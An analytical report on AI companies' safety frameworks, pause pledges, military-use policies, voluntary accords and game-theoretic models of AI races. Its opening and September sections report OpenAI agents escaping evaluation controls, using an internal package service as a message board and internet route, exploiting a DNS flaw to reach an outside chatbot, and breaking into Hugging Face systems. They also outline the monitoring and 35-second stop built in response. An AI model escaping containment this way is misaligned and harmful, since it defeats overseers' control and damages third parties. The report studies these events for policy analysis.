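In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release was mainly responsible. The agents used an internal service for software packages as a message board and as a way onto the internet. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

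On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the framework's highest threshold, in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. Version 2 of the framework says that OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. The framework did not specify them, as AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

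OpenAI paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet new, stricter controls. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. It had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and its new controls might count as the missing standard. But a company that writes the standard after it has the model can choose one that lets some of the work continue. A published threshold is meant to settle such matters before the company has a valuable model.

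OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring takes roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. Constantin overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the estimate does not cover all of OpenAI's computing. The monitoring became compulsory for training and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

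The episode is some evidence that a capability threshold can influence a company even when acting on it is expensive. It is harder to say how much the threshold mattered, because the company had just suffered an embarrassing break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI denied the measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. OpenAI's post cites both the break-in and Astra.

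### The September pause and the November measures

OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to 日本時事新聞, an agent working on a search task had found and used a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI used the pause to investigate and add two independent layers of blocks.

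On 18 November the company described its new practice in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As 日本時事新聞 summarises the document, OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review before each move to the next:

- During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection, in several layers of isolation. Its strongest models keep trying to break out, to find weaknesses, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
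- In internal use, staff can give the model access to the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI therefore tests its behaviour first and monitors all of its activity.
- After public release, OpenAI adds investigations of misuse across many accounts. For the most capable models, outsiders also run tests before the release.

The 35-second stop addresses the delay in September. It acts on the systems that run the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a particular program. If the central system fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. OpenAI also says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety is insufficient.

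OpenAI has been slower to turn stronger safeguards into commitments. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

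The competitor clause probably remains. When OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the framework, it did not say what would happen to the clause, and the detailed Japanese summary of the November document does not mention any change to it. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August posts, and it slowed down without first establishing that its competitors would do the same.

### Pausing at Google DeepMind and Meta

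Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, committed the company to act if a model reached an early warning level before safeguards were ready. The company "would put on hold further deployment or development" or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to keep the model from crossing the threshold without safeguards.

The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, contains a much broader reservation. It says that some safeguards do little for society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that Google's own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement and safeguards better than the rival's. Google's has neither condition, so the company could choose not to adopt a protocol without having to announce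 an exception.

Google's reasoning is sound for some safeguards. Expensive security at one company prevents less harm if thieves can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. The reasoning is less convincing for a filter on dangerous requests, because the filter still makes Google's own product harder to misuse.

Google DeepMind's third version, in September 2025, was stricter in other respects. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. The two companies compete for the same customers, so competition alone is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision.

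Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, the instruction for a high-risk model is "Do not release" and the instruction for a critical-risk model is "Stop development". A model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. If another developer has already released a model with the same ability, Meta's may no longer be unique, so rivals can keep the promise to stop development from ever applying, even without a separate clause about competitors. Meta also promised to protect a critical model from theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which allowed for cost from the start and left less to weaken later.

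### Limits on military use

In 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The list included weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said at the time that it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

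Google removed the whole list in February 2025. In its revised principles, it promises appropriate human oversight and due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it. It is much harder for an outsider to tell whether Google's oversight was "appropriate" than whether it had built a weapon.

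Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then removed the ban on "military and warfare" but still barred people from using its products to develop or use weapons. It said that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. By December it had agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones.

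Meta's licence for its Llama models also prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but kept the ban for most other users. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the US would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones.

The stated reasons for all these changes vary a good deal, and where a company did mention competition, it sometimes meant competition between countries.

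| Company | Earlier promise | Later text | Stated reason | Is competition documented as the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release only at "medium" risk or below after safeguards (2023) | Release a High model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (2025) | The lower grades played no part in decisions | No, only inferred |
| OpenAI | No exception for competitors (2023) | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones (2025) | A rival's system could raise the baseline risk | Yes, the clause is about rivals |
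| OpenAI | Track persuasion and limit release (2023) | Persuasion handled under other policies (2025) | It does not fit the definition of severe harm | No, and the inference is weak |
| Google DeepMind | Put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps (2024) | Adoption of protocols may depend on other developers (2025) | Some safeguards work only if all adopt them | Partly: the text cites other developers, but not lost business |
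| Google | No weapons or surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | Oversight, due diligence and respect for international law (2025) | Democracies should lead in AI | Yes, but between countries |
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use (until 2024) | No developing or using weapons (2024) | Clearer rules; useful national security work | No, only inferred |
| Meta | No military use of Llama (until 2024) | Exception for US agencies and contractors (2024) | American models should outdo Chinese ones | Yes, but between countries |

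### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered personal data into a detailed picture of someone's life.

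Anthropic refused to give way by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage American systems. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks. It said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, though critics doubted that the wording was as firm as Anthropic's.

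Three days before the deadline, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, yet it kept its military limits when the government was threatening immediate punishment. One likely reason is that the limits were narrow. They excluded two uses by one customer and did not require Anthropic to stop developing AI while its rivals continued. It was also clear what giving way would mean, because the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to remove the limits. The refusal also brought some benefits, and within days Claude topped Apple's US download chart. Even so, Anthropic suffered real losses by keeping its stated limits, and a competitor took the work.

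Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Neither court had made a final ruling at that point. Anthropic was still shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with other federal agencies.

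## Industry-wide pledges and whether companies kept them

Readers can compare versions of a company's policy to see which promises it has dropped. Checking whether the company keeps its remaining promises is harder, because much of the relevant work happens in private. Most researchers who have tried started from joint pledges, because they could then use the same criteria to score every company that agreed to them.

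### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems for safety, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to invest in protection against hackers and disloyal insiders. The eight commitments also covered labeling AI-generated material and reporting publicly on what each model can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

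The September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* set loose terms. Its promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the company's best existing one, so they did not cover cheaper, weaker releases. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. No outside body was responsible for checking compliance in the meantime, and the administration that collected the promises left office in January 2025.

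In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score the sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept the eight commitments. The average score was about 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. The companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17 percent, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

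The eleven companies that earned no marks for securing their model weights may still be guarding them, because the researchers scored only what companies disclosed. Companies have a decent reason not to publish details of their security, but five disclosed enough to earn some marks, so it is evidently possible to say something useful without helping thieves. For most of the signatories, the public cannot tell whether they kept one of the most important promises on the list. The overall average of 53 percent likewise means that companies showed they had done about half of what the rubric asked for, and they may have done some of the rest without disclosing it.

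### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 made promises that were easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. It would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised to be open about how it was carrying out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

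In December 2025, METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies, including ten of the sixteen original signatories. Two of the other six signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), still had no published framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

Some of the companies that did publish were late. Elon Musk's company xAI posted a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. In May, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks the Seoul commitments, pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline too. xAI published the final version in August.

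Google had its framework on time, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing its safety tests. It published a short version about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and it had labelled the March release experimental. Having no framework is a plain breach, but it is hard to settle whether a late report on one model is also a breach, because the Seoul text requires openness without setting a date by which a company must report on each model.

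### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than one pledge, assessing nine companies with 37 indicators in six domains. For the fourth edition, published in July, the institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then each graded the companies in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

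| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
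| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies did worst in existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. OpenAI's overall grade fell from a C+ in the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary, and the institute still gives it a C+ in one part of its commentary.

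Some of the indicators compare what a company says with what it does. The clearest example is whistleblowing, where the reviewers examined both the written policy and the company's treatment of people who raised concerns. They found that the two did not match at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

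For risk assessment, the institute asked reviewers to consider tests that companies had carried out. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people with a dangerous task, which the fictional developer Alder does before each release. Almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations, and developers paid some of the outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

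The institute also reports in the index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as a model approaches a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pledge depend on competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The policy texts support the institute's finding for Anthropic and OpenAI. "Voided" is a strong word for Google, because its first framework already allowed it to take other steps instead of pausing.

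All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised not to develop or release a model that poses intolerable risks. The promise has no exception for what competitors do, so a company policy that includes one is hard to reconcile with it. It is still unclear whether any of the four is in breach, because each company sets its own risk thresholds and can change them.

The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all spoken in favour of being able to slow down or pause AI development. But none of them committed to going first, and they would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

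### How much weight the grades can bear

The institute relies on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official statements are true, so a company that discloses little loses marks even if it behaves well. The institute did not try to assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely publish anything about it. Five companies returned the questionnaire, and the four that did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) took the bottom four places. Lack of disclosure probably accounts for some of the F grades, but Mistral's last place also reflects its models' poor results on standard safety tests, which need no cooperation from the company.

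Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and some did not grade every domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a C reflects agreement or the average of an A and an F. Comparisons with earlier editions are also unreliable because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

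The Future of Life Institute is not a neutral examiner either. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement, although opposing the ban does not break a promise. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire.

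Beside the results, the Future of Life Institute quotes one of the reviewers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' written policies, which still require some safeguards.

These objections cast more doubt on the exact scores than on the main findings. Two questionable indicators out of 37 cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, though the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful. The finding on pause commitments does not depend on the reviewers' weights, because anyone can compare the policies. But it concerns only what companies promise, and the index contains no case of a company that reached its own stopping point and carried on.

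### What the companies would have done anyway

Even a perfect score would not show whether the pledge made any difference. Suppose a company signs a joint pledge to let outside experts test its models, and a researcher later confirms that it does. The company would get full marks, but if it had hired the same experts a year before signing, the pledge did not lead to the testing. A rival that had never allowed outside testing and now allows half of what it promised would get half marks, even though the pledge may have changed its behaviour a good deal.

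A study that scores companies against their pledges can show whether they kept them. To measure whether the pledges changed what companies did, a researcher would also need to know how the same companies would have acted without them. This is difficult because companies are most likely to sign pledges to do what they already planned to do.

The Seoul commitments allow a rough test of whether a pledge changes what companies do, because they set a deadline for a document that most signatories did not yet have. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks when the summit opened. Of the thirteen other original signatories, seven had published one by December 2025. Several of these, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, had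 no framework in June 2026. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is weak evidence, however, because Mistral and Z.ai signed and had none either, and Chinese companies work under different rules. Still, the pledge probably caused some companies to write a framework, or at least to write it sooner.

Whether the frameworks changed what those companies built or released is much less certain. The index's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because its framework has no procedure for linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Yet xAI received a D for safety frameworks, slightly above the D- given to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published a framework. A company can earn some credit in an index, and presumably with the public, for a document that commits it to very little.

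### The White House accord of September 2026

The US government returned to voluntary pledges in early August 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed at a White House meeting to a framework that lets the government review frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders do not know which models it covers or where its thresholds lie, so they cannot judge whether the companies are keeping to it.

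The next pledge was public. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The document is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that a company training frontier models should have:

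1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. The company should also ensure that its models do not break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

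The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. None of the four layers limits what a company may build or requires it to pause.

The checking therefore falls to each company's own staff and directors and to an outside auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies for deceptive practices. That leaves conscience and reputation to hold companies to the accord, much as they hold doctors to a modern medical oath.

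The companies have since agreed with the White House's AI task force on deadlines for the accord, according to a report by the news site Semafor cited in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. They must have their internal safety teams and outside evaluators in place by 31 December 2026, and their internal controls and board committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The deadlines make compliance easier to judge than under the 2023 commitments, because an outsider can check on a given date whether a committee exists.

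Reactions to the accord differed mostly over what should come after it. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", a phrase Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also used. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says it leaves questions open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

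Like the 2023 commitments, the accord mentions possible future laws, but only vaguely. The 2023 signatories expected regulation to replace their promises. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose, so it may be needed for some time.

The accord adds more in some layers than in others. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that leading developers already had internal controls like those in the first layer. Those controls did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July. A company could comply with much of the first layer without changing what it does, and would still score well in a study of compliance.

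The third and fourth layers would require more change. In June, the index's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, Google DeepMind had no formal audit, and Meta's framework gave the board no power over releases. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears directly from the safety team might make such warnings harder to ignore. But Mascellino describes the committee's job as overseeing, receiving reports and seeing that problems get fixed, and he does not mention a power to stop a release.

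xAI will be the most informative case. The reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team there in June, and no audit or oversight body in its framework. If xAI has a working team, an outside evaluator and a board committee by the end of January, the accord will have a better claim to have changed something than if Anthropic or OpenAI can show the same. Even then the cause would be uncertain, since the summer's break-ins gave every developer other reasons to tighten its controls.

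### The Dumfries House Principles

The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among leaders, published ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. King Charles had invited people from the industry to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The text was then developed in further confidential talks, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

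The principles are broader than the accord. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) summarises them: AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should reach people fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse adds that developers are to build systems that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stay under human control. These aims are reasonable, but someone would have to turn them into specific requirements before anyone could judge whether a company had met them. Wang and colleagues had to do this even for the White House commitments, which were more concrete.

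Nobody is assigned to check compliance. The foundation says the principles are not intended to prescribe a system of regulation, and Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that there is no mechanism for enforcing them. A company that ignored them would risk some embarrassment and perhaps lose the King's goodwill.

Accounts differ on who made the promise. LaCasse, citing the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, whereas Faisal writes that the document has no list of signatories and that people from these companies and Amazon agreed on the text. If Faisal is right, the companies discussed and endorsed the text, but a later chief executive could say with some justification that the company never signed anything. Researchers could score the 2023 White House commitments because they had the names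 of sixteen companies to start from.

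## Why competition undermines a promise made alone

Several AI companies say they want the option of slowing down, but the Future of Life Institute found none willing to go first. They face a collective action problem. All would gain if they all held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone. A small game with invented payoffs shows why a promise tends to fail in that situation and what would have to change for it to hold.

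### Two developers and a temptation

Alder, the invented developer, has one rival, Birch. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to keep its safeguards or drop them and launch sooner. The payoffs stand for everything each company's managers care about, including profit, reputation and the risk of a disaster that would hurt them too.

| | Birch keeps | Birch drops |
|---|---|---|
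| Alder keeps | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 1, Birch 4 |
| Alder drops | Alder 4, Birch 1 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch keeps its safeguards, Alder gets 3 by keeping its own and 4 by dropping them. If Birch drops its safeguards, Alder gets 1 by keeping its own and 2 by dropping them. Alder therefore gains 1 by dropping its safeguards whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. Both drop them and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can lead to this worse outcome even if neither company is malicious or mistaken about the risk.

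A promise alone does not help. If Alder announces that it will keep its safeguards and Birch believes it, Birch still does better by dropping its own, getting 4 instead of 3.

Suppose a company pays a penalty F whenever it drops its safeguards, which could be a fine or the value of the customers and staff who leave. Dropping alone then yields 4 − F and dropping together yields 2 − F, so keeping the safeguards is better in both cases if F is greater than 1. If outsiders detect a breach only with probability p, the expected penalty is p × F, so F must exceed 1/p. If they detect one breach in four, F must exceed 4, the full payoff from dropping alone. Doubling the chance of detection halves the penalty needed, so more inspection can partly replace larger penalties.

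Repetition can also support a promise. Suppose the companies play the game repeatedly, and any breach ends cooperation for good. Let w be the weight a company gives to the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the promise forever is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). Dropping it now brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2w/(1 − w). Keeping it is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2w, or w ≥ 1/2. At w = 1/2, losing one point in every later round (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) exactly offsets the one point gained now.

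That result depends on Birch noticing at once. If Alder can drop its safeguards for two rounds before Birch reacts, w must be at least 0.71. The result also holds only if later rounds matter. A company that expects its next model to automate AI research may believe that the first company to do so wins permanently, which leaves it little reason to protect a reputation for keeping its word.

### When a joint pledge is enough

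The result changes if dropping safeguards alone yields 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid a company that drops its safeguards when its rival does not. If Birch keeps its safeguards, Alder now prefers to keep its own, since 3 is more than 2.5. If Birch drops them, Alder still prefers to drop its own. This is called an assurance game, and it can settle with both companies keeping their safeguards or with both dropping them.

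Which of the two happens depends on what each company expects of the other. If Alder thinks Birch will keep its promise with probability q, keeping is worth 3q + (1 − q) to Alder and dropping is worth 2.5q + 2(1 − q), so keeping is better when q exceeds two thirds. If both companies believe a joint pledge, it can raise q above that level. Neither then has a reason to break the pledge, so it needs no penalty. In the prisoner's dilemma, even complete confidence that the other company will keep its promise does not help, because a company gains the most by dropping its own promise while its rival keeps.

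It is hard to tell which game real AI developers are playing. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, meaning that everybody knows this and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge would be very useful in an assurance game. But keeping the promise alone is worth only 1 in either game, so developers' reluctance to go first is consistent with both.

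Companies' statements that they would slow down if others did are not much better evidence. Even a company in a prisoner's dilemma wants its rival to hold back, so it has reason to sound cooperative. Its willingness to be checked is more informative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that every frontier developer admit outside evaluators to verify whether it keeps its commitments, which has some precedent in bank supervision. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and such evaluators have since begun work there. In the game, this access raises p, though p matters only if a company loses something when it is caught.

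Amodei also believes that companies can change the payoffs themselves, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that drops safeguards loses some of its best applicants, and the 4 in the table should be lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practice whether or not it influenced them. The evidence for the effect also comes mainly from Amodei, whose strategy as Anthropic's chief executive depends on it.

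### What an oath would add to the game

Individuals who swear an oath have it on their conscience if they break it. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes a developer who notices that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that correcting it would make the product perform worse. The developer tells management, which is indifferent and may threaten to find somebody else. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai say they generalised the example from many developers who approached them at conferences, often to ask whether to risk their jobs.

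A sworn engineer refuses the work if the guilt of doing it would be worse than losing the job. Whether that restrains the company depends on how many people refuse and how hard they are to replace. Suppose Alder gains 1 by dropping the safeguards, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and each refusal reduces that gain by 0.05 through recruitment and delay. More than twenty engineers would have to refuse before Alder preferred to keep the safeguards. If the work depends on specialists who are harder to replace, and each refusal reduces the gain by 0.4, three refusals are enough.

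An oath confined to Alder would also leave Birch free to drop its own safeguards, so Alder would get 1 and Birch 4. The oath has to bind people across the labour market both companies hire from. Strümke and colleagues argue for such a professional code, modelled on medicine. They say that if no company could find developers willing to do unethical work, the companies would escape their own dilemma too, and a developer who refused would be protected because no colleague would take over. The argument is logically sound, but its condition would be hard to meet. A company needs only enough willing people to do the work, and they may sincerely disagree with their colleagues about what is unethical. Strümke and colleagues also consider legislation necessary.

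The July statement suggests that concern is widespread even among people a company would struggle to replace. However, the signatories asked a government to act and did not pledge to refuse any work, so their signatures are weak evidence of how many would make the sacrifices an oath would require.

### Models of AI races

Researchers have built more detailed models of the same problem. In the best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely,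 where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capability exactly, then in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its choice, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the other team would benefit from cutting its own precautions enough to overtake. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2. The caution a leader can sustain therefore grows in proportion to its lead, which fits Anthropic's current policy of promising a delay mainly when it is clearly ahead.

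Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger also rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. This weakens the case for companies publishing their progress. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements, and companies need much of the same information to verify an agreement.

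*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, models races in which companies copy whatever strategy has worked for others. Each company chooses between safe development and a faster, cheaper, unsafe kind that risks a setback that would wipe out its gains. In a short race, the outcome depends on the size of that risk. If the risk is high, companies choose safety on their own. If it is low, everyone benefits from speed, and compulsory precautions would reduce that benefit. Regulation clearly helps only when the risk is intermediate, because companies then race ahead even though all would do better by being careful. An important limitation for AI is that the model measures the common good by the developers' own payoffs, so it leaves out harm to the public unless the developers bear it.

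In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues model a race in which companies choose whether to join a safety agreement. Other companies or a government punish only those that join and then break it. In a short race, this produced good results at every level of risk, because companies could commit themselves where caution was valuable and stay out where it was not. These commitments are voluntary only in that companies choose whether to join, since those that do face sanctions for a breach. The White House announced no sanctions for its accord of September 2026. The result supports enforceable agreements but is not evidence for pledges that a company can break without penalty.

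All of these models assume their payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones. They help identify which facts matter, such as the size of the lead or the speed of detection, but they cannot show how an actual company would behave.

### Should a careful developer carry on?

Anthropic defended dropping its pause commitment by arguing that a careful developer who stopped alone would make the world less safe. The argument needs four premises:

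1. The others would continue at about the same speed if the careful developer stopped.
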